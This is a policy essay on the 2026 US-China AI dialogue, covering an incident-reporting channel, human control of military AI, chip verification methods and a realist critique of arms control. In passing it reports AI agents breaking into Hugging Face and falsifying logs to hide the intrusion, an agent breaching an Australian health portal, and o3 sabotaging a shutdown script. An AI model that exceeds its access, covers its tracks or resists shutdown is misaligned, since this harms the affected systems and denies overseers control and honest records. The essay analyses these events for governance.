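### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced the following week that the leaders had agreed to launch an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

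Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had already said as much on television, where he spoke of a "protocol" that would keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. He had a specific danger in mind, since the American company Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from public release because hackers could exploit it. The two governments were also accusing each other of bad faith. The White House had complained of "industrial-scale" theft of American technology by Chinese entities, and Beijing had blocked the American company Meta from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents.

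Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that negotiators discuss high-end chip exports in separate meetings. At Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation brought the chip dispute into the AI talks, and each side ended up listing its grievances.

The first round took place in September, during trade talks in New York. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), published in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, reports that China's Commerce Ministry placed the meeting under the two countries' existing trade consultations. So economic officials were now handling a subject that security officials and diplomats had handled in 2024.

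### Washington, September 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The American list of outcomes, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, includes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026. It also includes a channel between the two governments for SI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two points but calls the subject artificial intelligence throughout.

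The American fact sheet also claims that the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote online that Xi seemed to like the new term. According to Mint, an Indian newspaper, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". Chinese officials still say "artificial intelligence", so China has acknowledged the American term without adopting it, much as the United States acknowledged China's view of Taiwan in 1972.

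Many researchers use "superintelligence" (SI) for future systems that far exceed human ability, while the Trump administration uses it for the whole field of AI. An agreement on "SI incidents" could therefore cover ordinary chatbots or only the most advanced systems, and neither government has published a definition.

The two sides also count the rounds differently. China says the first took place in September. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports a US administration plan for "inaugural" talks in November, although the White House itself wrote of the "next" exchange.

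Trump and Xi described the competition differently. Financial Express' *US-China talks* reports that Xi, at the White House, compared it to a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other and nobody has to lose. Two months later, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins".

### How an incident channel could work

Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in May 2026. The two governments added a means of reporting accidents because of several that summer involving AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

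Neither government has published a design for the channel. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked American specialists how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought it would most likely be used when an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

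The break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold if the platform had been Chinese, but perhaps not Chan's, since nobody was hurt. A low threshold would bring early warnings, but also many trivial ones and considerable embarrassment for both governments. A high one would avoid the embarrassment but delay notice until the damage was done.

If an American company's agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese hospital's network, the company would first have to notice and then tell its own government. Triolo pointed out that both countries would need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents. American officials would then decide whether the incident met the agreed threshold and, if it did, notify their Chinese counterparts. To be useful, the notice would have to identify the affected systems and explain how to shut the agent out. Triolo thought this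 work would need dedicated technical staff, either in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, added that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, the message should quickly reach the two leaders.

The first step, identifying the source of an attack, may be the slowest. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI found only on the 20th that its agents were probably responsible. Had the victim been a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have had a week to wonder whether the US government was attacking it, and Washington could not have honestly ruled out an American source.

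Secrecy is the other practical obstacle. A notice explaining how an agent escaped also reveals to a rival a weakness in an American or Chinese laboratory, and perhaps what the laboratory's newest model can do. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in periods of tension but would last only if both sides could protect such information.

The rules for reporting nuclear accidents offer a precedent for an AI channel. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. That September, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to report immediately any accident whose radiation may cross a border and affect another state's safety. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and maintain a contact point that others can always reach. The United States and China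 both joined. An AI channel would need equivalents of all these provisions, but none has been made public so far. It is also unclear whether governments would be required to send notices or merely allowed to.

Sisson divided the possible incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks using AI. The channel suits accidents much better. A government that has launched an attack will not report it, and it might use the channel to pass off the attack as an accident. The other side would know it could be deceived this way, so even an honest notice would need some supporting evidence.

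Like the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, the channel will work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The September summit addressed this problem separately, with the two militaries agreeing to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to KBC's *China, US forge eight-point consensus after Xi-Trump talks* (2026). An AI channel run by technical staff might be easier to keep open than a military one, because a notice from engineers commits nobody to a political position.

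### Bessent's speech and the chip rule

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the governments to use the next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This went further than the September texts, which promised only an exchange of views. He added that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

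Six days later, and three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. Earlier controls had mostly stopped companies from shipping the best chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet. The new rules restrict this kind of remote use of certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times (2026).

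The United States still allows some chip sales to China. In December 2025, Trump decided to let the American company Nvidia sell China its H200 chip in return for a quarter of the revenue. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy under licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China wanted to build its own. He also thought China's chipmakers were many years behind, a view he had reason to hold as an official defending the controls.

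The rule did not stop the summit or the dialogue, so in that sense Sun's advice to keep chips apart from AI safety has worked so far. But following that advice also leaves the American policy that China most wants to change out of the dialogue.

### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for closer communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. He had said much the same in Washington.

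Bessent announced a more specific agreement the next day. He told CNBC that, under it, a human would always have a part in "any military decisions" made by SI, and that no system would carry out "major military actions" on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this pledge.

Bessent's two phrases describe different rules. Both navies already have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. A promise would raise questions about these guns if it covered every military decision, but not if it covered only major actions. Later in the interview he said the agreement meant that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, so the narrower reading is probably right. Even that leaves "major" and "involved" undefined, and an officer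 who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in some sense.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said that the Chinese army had sought to use AI to act faster than its opponents. The United States is moving the same way. On 30 September its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Two Senate bills on human responsibility in AI-assisted warfare, introduced in June, had not passed.

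The Shenzhen pledge covers more than nuclear weapons, unlike the Lima pledge, but there is less reason to rely on it. In Lima in 2024, both governments endorsed the same sentence. In 2026 one American official described the Shenzhen agreement, but China has not put it in writing and could later give a different account without contradicting any text.

### Limits on development and global rules

The two governments have not agreed to limit how powerful AI systems may become, how much computing power a company may use to train them, or how fast anyone may release them. No published outcome of the three summits of 2026 lists such limits as a subject for negotiation. Bessent gave the American reason after Shenzhen, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that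 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the September results might already be close to the most that current relations allow. He thought the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

Trump has sent mixed signals about AI rules. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the APEC summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and would not allow it, Interfax-Ukraine reports. But he called the technology only "almost completely good" and said it needed watching. Around the same time he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and on 20 November he spoke of "joint guardrails".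 These statements are consistent if he would accept modest rules agreed with Xi but not rules set by an international body. He has not said what the joint guardrails are.

The United States took its position on international bodies before this dialogue began. At the Paris summit on AI in February 2025, it refused to sign a declaration that China and about sixty other countries supported. That September, a White House adviser told the UN that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

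China wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI. A few days after the Washington summit, Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for AI governance and in the same answer repeated that the UN should lead in making it fairer. In 2025 China had also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. China benefits from this position because many developing countries support it at the UN and because global rules would most restrict the country in the lead. The position is also vague, since Guo did not say what the UN should be able to forbid or whether China would let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

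The gap was narrower in 2024, when the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use AI in July. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution. But neither resolution was binding, so neither country had to change its policy to support them.

### After Shenzhen

Both governments had said that the next round of the dialogue would be in or by November, but neither appears to have announced a separate round of AI talks by the last week of the month. News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade in* (2026) reports that the first bilateral meeting after the summit, on 23 and 24 November, was about agriculture. Washington may regard the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had interpreted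 the September fact sheet that way, and Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. But the two presidents spoke for an hour, mostly about other subjects, and could not have settled a threshold for notices or a list of contacts in that time.

The two countries' next chance to negotiate is the Group of 20 (G20) summit, the main forum of large economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and officials have also left the final tariff cuts for Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The summit is unlikely to produce wider rules on AI. The United States, as host, had already cut back the G20's agenda by July, when sources described the summit as a good backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect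 ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*).

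## Does the programme of accommodation suit the rivalry over AI?

Trump and Xi have agreed to talk about advanced AI and to report accidents to each other. Morgenthau would have asked for more, because he thought rivals could bargain safely only after each had limited its aims, defined its vital interests and stopped weak allies from deciding for it. He died in 1980 and left no advice on advanced AI. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023), the best-known argument for applying Cold War diplomacy to AI, draws on nuclear history and does not mention Morgenthau. Applying his conditions to AI is therefore mostly inference, though other writers have debated many of the same questions in different terms.

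### Are both sides' aims limited?

In December 2025, after signing an order on AI regulation, Trump said there could be only one winner, probably either the United States or China, according to *ABŞ maliyyə naziri* (2025), a story from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The Pentagon was less absolute in its strategy for 2026, where it described "a decent peace" as possible on terms that favoured Americans but that China could live with. This is close to what Morgenthau meant by limited aims.

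Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, say the Pentagon's claim has no substance. They think China wants to remake the world order and is planning to invade Taiwan. They adapt the strategist Colin Gray's maxim that arms races are about politics. Morgenthau held the same view, but he concluded that rivals should settle their political quarrel first, while Dodge and Hochberg conclude that nobody can settle this one.

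Morgenthau's test for telling limited aims from unlimited ones works badly for AI, because a new technology could overturn the status quo whatever its owner intends. Bessent said at the same event in 2025 that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would be pointless if Chinese AI could get past it. If the first country to build a far superior AI system could disarm the others, even a government with modest aims would have reason to fear its rival's research.

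The evidence on whether the contest has a single winner is mixed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, reportedly trained for under $6 million, that was good enough for many tasks and much cheaper than its American competitors. This suggests that a lead in AI can be short. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and found that the company was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, and thought the true pace could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one.

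If a company is six months ahead of a rival and makes progress 1.9 times as fast, its lead after a year will be nearly 17 months of progress at the rival's pace. The rival can also use AI to speed up its research, so the real gap would probably grow more slowly, but the calculation shows why governments worry about falling behind.

The safest concessions are again those that would do little harm if the rival turned out to want everything. A false accident report from China would do the United States limited harm, but the United States could lose its lead if it joined a halt to training that China secretly ignored.

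### Vital interests without a map

Morgenthau's account of vital interests began with territory, which a government can mark on a map. AI is harder to divide because it is a general tool. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign, so a government cannot simply separate dangerous models from useful ones.

Governments could instead define their vital interests by the acts that threaten them. By Morgenthau's definition, an AI attack on the network that controls a country's nuclear weapons would threaten a vital interest, but losing customers to a foreign chatbot would not. The pledges made in Lima and Shenzhen are about acts of this kind. Kissinger and Allison describe a related interest that Washington and Moscow shared. Each feared terrorists might steal a bomb from the other, so both found it useful to explain how they guarded their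 weapons. Bessent's proposal in May 2026 to keep the strongest models away from criminals and terrorists rests on similar reasoning.

The United States and China may disagree about which acts threaten their institutions. The Chinese Communist Party censors what its citizens read, so it may see free access to foreign chatbots as a threat to its rule, much as East Germany's leaders feared contact with the West. The United States treats its lead in AI as a protection in itself. Two countries cannot both be ahead, so Morgenthau's method would require them to redefine that interest to suit both. Nixon did something like this in January 1969, when he said he preferred the term "sufficiency" to nuclear superiority. Neither Trump nor Xi has said how much AI would be sufficient.

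The rivalry over AI is partly territorial, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's most advanced chips on an island that Beijing claims and Washington helps to arm.

### Would a sphere of chips and cloud services hold?

A sphere of influence in AI would presumably consist of countries that buy one power's chips, rent its cloud computing and run its models. Part of this already exists, since the US government controls where companies may sell the best American chips.

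However, technology still crosses the boundary. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misstating the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed more than fifty Chinese tender documents and found at least eleven organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. In the other direction, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were offering DeepSeek's model to their customers within weeks of its release.

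Morgenthau wanted a wide space between the two lines, and quoted Burke's remark that "vicinity" makes nations natural enemies. Computer networks make all countries neighbours. An AI agent that escapes from a test in California could enter a Chinese network within seconds. No buffer zone would give either government time to find out what had happened, so an incident channel has to provide that time.

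A sphere of influence also needs the rival's acceptance. China objects to the American chip controls and is building its own chips to escape them, so the controls are closer to containment than to a sphere. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold over key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. China has little reason to accept a limit that it expects to overcome.

### Who are the weak allies?

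Morgenthau warned against letting a weak ally make a nation's decisions for it, with governments like Turkey's in 1853 in mind. By inference, the nearest equivalents in AI are private companies. *The Path to AI Arms Control* stresses that governments led the bomb's development, whereas companies lead in AI and are sure to give national interests too little weight as they compete with one another. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any decision by the US government.

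Washington can overrule its companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew Mythos and Fable from public release. But companies can limit what a government can offer. In the 1990s American drug makers lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The United States rejected the inspection protocol in 2001.

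AI companies have similar fears. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Anthropic had invited METR in, and it would be unlikely to show more to an inspector from China.

Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, are the hardest to restrain, because nobody can recall a model after people have copied it. One laboratory could therefore make an irreversible decision for both great powers.

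Some militarily weak countries are strong in the chip industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two of the three companies that make the necessary memory are South Korean. The Dutch and South Korean governments could obstruct a bargain over chips if Washington and Beijing ignored them.

### Counting launchers and counting chips

SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could count. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements experts can check, while AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome in advance. Kissinger and Allison drew the same contrast between countable weapons and software.

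Many researchers would count chips instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the view of Mauricio Baker, an AI policy researcher, that governments could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they focused on hardware and developed the right methods in time.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how this could work and where it would fail. They measure computing sites in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites.

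| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power needed | Cooling equipment | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a fairly small building | Mostly, unless the owner hides it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Much less reliably |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | No |

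The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study, in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably detect smaller sites than that.

Sales records help with the rest. Of roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They conclude that no one could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site of 100,000 would be hard to hide.

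A hidden data centre matters more in AI than a hidden missile did in 1972. One with 100,000 chips would hold about half of one per cent of the world total. The same share of the Soviet Union's 1,618 land-based missile launchers would have been eight, too few to change the balance. But 100,000 chips might be enough to train a dangerous system, depending on where an agreement set its limit, so verification would have to be more thorough than it was for SALT I.

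New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a monitored site. But they did not study how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the main difficulty between rivals. Most of these companies are in countries friendly to Washington, so Beijing would rely on its rival's friends for much of the evidence.

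Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. The same chips can run an existing chatbot, which an agreement might allow, or train a more powerful model, which it might forbid. SALT II's counting rule for multiple warheads dealt with a similar problem by assuming the worst. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, is similarly cautious. It would require owners to switch off any group of chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors to confirm that the chips stay off. This rule is hard to evade, but it would shut down services that people use.

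Other methods would let the chips keep working. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one in which a developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training and inspectors rerun parts of that training to check whether the results match. It also describes sealed devices that would record what a chip does and destroy their own secret keys if anyone broke in. But it cites a judgement that remote enforcement through hardware is "highly speculative" and "unproven".

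*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes the simpler idea of monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world, so that neither country has to trust chips the other controls. An agreement could also limit how fast chips exchange data, to help inspectors tell training from ordinary use of a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, warns that developers may learn to combine many small sites for one large training run. If they do, exempting small sites would be unsafe.

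Finished models are even harder to control. A government can cut up a missile in front of foreign inspectors, but it can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

Satellites can monitor the largest data centres roughly as they monitored missile silos. Checking the work done inside would require something closer to the INF Treaty's inspections, and Morgenthau's view that political change must come first still looks right for those.

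### Thirty months of talks

Kissinger and Allison thought that AI was advancing too fast for lengthy negotiations. A common measure of its speed is METR's "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, measured in human expert time, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a 50 per cent chance of success. The horizon has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review.

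The SALT I talks lasted 30 months. If the length of the tasks AI systems can manage doubles every four months, systems that could manage one-hour tasks when such talks opened would manage tasks of about 180 hours, more than a month of full-time work, by the time the leaders signed. The Soviet force of land-based missiles grew by less than half during SALT I.

| Negotiation | Length | Doublings at four months each | Growth in task length |
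|---|---|---|---|
| Final talks on the Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 10 days | 0.1 | 6 per cent |
| Convention on reporting nuclear accidents, 1986 | 5 months | 1.25 | 2.4 times |
| SALT I, 1969–72 | 30 months | 7.5 | 180 times |
| SALT II, 1972–79 | 79 months | 20 | Nearly 900,000 times |

In the last row, a one-hour task becomes several centuries of work. This is not a sensible forecast, and it is a good reason to be careful with the row above it.

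The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. Over 30 months, this would mean growth of between about 110 and 320 times. The horizons were much less certain, and one kind of error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low.

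It is less clear what a doubling of an AI's time horizon means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two to thirty minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

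The tasks are also mostly software work with results that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported METR's newer tests, which included longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. He relies on OpenAI's data about its own work, where the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implied.

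If Naam is right that AI's abilities in real work double every year, systems would still improve nearly sixfold during talks that lasted 30 months, as SALT I's did. A ceiling based on what models can do would probably be out of date before anyone signed it. A ceiling on computing power would also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. If a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement halves every year, it would need about 18,000 after 30 months. Ten months later it would need only 10,000, around the size at which satellites start to miss sites, so delay makes an agreement harder to verify as well as harder to write.

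Rules about conduct go out of date more slowly. A promise that humans will control the launch of nuclear weapons means the same thing however capable the software becomes. Governments could also set short, renewable limits and have a standing commission adjust them. Trump and Xi's first two summits of 2026 were about four months apart, or one doubling. The leaders meet often enough to keep such limits current, but their technical officials would have to meet that often too.

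### Talks, threats and the search for a lead

Kissinger and Allison wanted the two presidents to meet privately and explain how each saw the dangers and what he was doing to prevent his companies from exporting them. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then advise both governments. They rejected a pause in development and a global controlling body because both would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They claimed that no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use against it. That claim is too strong, because their own article lists the ABM Treaty, in which two rivals agreed to give up most of their missile defences. But those rivals could check each other's compliance, and the parties to an agreement on AI could not.

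Kissinger had been more doubtful earlier. In 2019 he said that in AI "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons" (MIT Technology Review, *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger*, 2019). More recent supporters of talks have modest aims. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim for now was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home. Chris McGuire doubted that the September summit could have achieved much more, but still thought dialogue could build confidence.

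A second approach relies on threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes what they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country tried to build a system that could dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project with covert action, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bombs. Expecting this, no government would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

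*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage could escalate into war. If laboratories became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the threat would depend on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. The scheme also requires solving the verification problem, because a government cannot threaten a project it cannot find. An accident could also lead to escalation. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory by mistake, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing could easily take it for the sabotage it had been told to expect. Deterrence and bargaining worked together in the Cold War, and this scheme would need a channel for discussing incidents even more than ordinary rivalry does.

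Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to secure its lead and deny China the means to catch up. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty while the Chinese government would ignore it, and that a general slowdown would help whoever is behind. They also think meaningful verification is almost impossible. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing most of this argument, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them. The argument therefore has to rest on the public evidence it cites.

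Their view has some historical support. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 convention that banned it. But the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union broadly kept to the SALT limits on launchers, which satellites could check. Their other example is Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty, but they say the Allies knew about these, so the problem was a lack of will to enforce the treaty.

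They also cite smuggled chips and rented cloud computing as proof that nobody could enforce a treaty, but the same leaks weaken the controls they recommend. They can answer that Washington can tighten its own controls without China's consent. Even so, their position has the weakness of Acheson's in the 1950s, because they do not say when the lead would be large enough to use. If the West's advantage in chips is going to shrink, Washington will have less to offer Beijing later. Going as fast as possible is also hard to reconcile with a 2025 experiment they cite, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it had.

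Advocates of binding global rules start from dangers of this kind. Scher and his colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips. Satellites can reliably detect only groups about 600 times larger than that, so the treaty would depend on chip tracking, honest declarations and informants. Other published proposals set the threshold for a ban up to a thousand times higher.

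Morgenthau's objection to world government applies to these plans too, since an international body would need the authority to switch off an American or Chinese data centre. An international inspectorate would also take time to set up. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, took thirteen years after its founding to agree on its model for inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that a similar agency for AI would begin with American allies and without China.

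But the advocates have a strong reply to Morgenthau. Accommodation manages what rivals may do to each other. If the greater danger is that a laboratory loses control of its own AI system, two governments could fully respect each other's vital interests and still be destroyed. Talks would have to deal with that danger directly, as the incident channel begins to do.

### What would the other countries get?

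A bargain between Washington and Beijing would help other countries if it made war or a serious AI accident less likely, but they would have no part in negotiating it. The incident channel is bilateral, and nothing published obliges either power to warn a third country. An OpenAI agent breached a health data portal in Australia, an American ally that the channel does not cover.

Kissinger and Allison's history shows how such a bargain could hurt outsiders. They note that the two nuclear superpowers had a joint interest in keeping other states from getting the bomb, and they count the resulting Non-Proliferation Treaty among the most important achievements of the period. The treaty has 186 members without nuclear weapons, and most of them are still waiting for the disarmament it promised. An agreement to keep the strongest AI models from spreading might protect everyone from terrorists, but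 it would also shield the two leading countries from competition. Countries that rely on free open-weight models would lose most. China would also suffer politically, because it has presented itself as the champion of developing countries in AI.

Smaller states have more influence here than Hungary had in 1956. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could refuse to supply the evidence or enforce the controls that a bargain over chips would need. Other states could organise without waiting for such a bargain. *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a discussion of Kissinger's proposal by an Australian writer in The Strategist, proposes extending the Australia Group, in which countries coordinate controls on the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons, to cover AI models that could help people make them. China does not belong to the group, so this would restrict the spread of dangerous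 knowledge without binding one of the two leading producers of AI models.

Agreements between two powers have sometimes led to wider ones. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. Their agreement never came into force, but it helped lead to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans these weapons for all its members and which nearly all countries have joined. The convention lets members demand inspections at short notice, though no government had requested one by 2021, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

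The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, treats its members unequally. By this comparison, a Chinese-American promise never to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, or to report escaped agents to whichever country they reach, could become a general rule. Other countries would find it much harder to accept a promise about who may own the largest data centres, and the two governments with the most to gain from it would be enforcing it.
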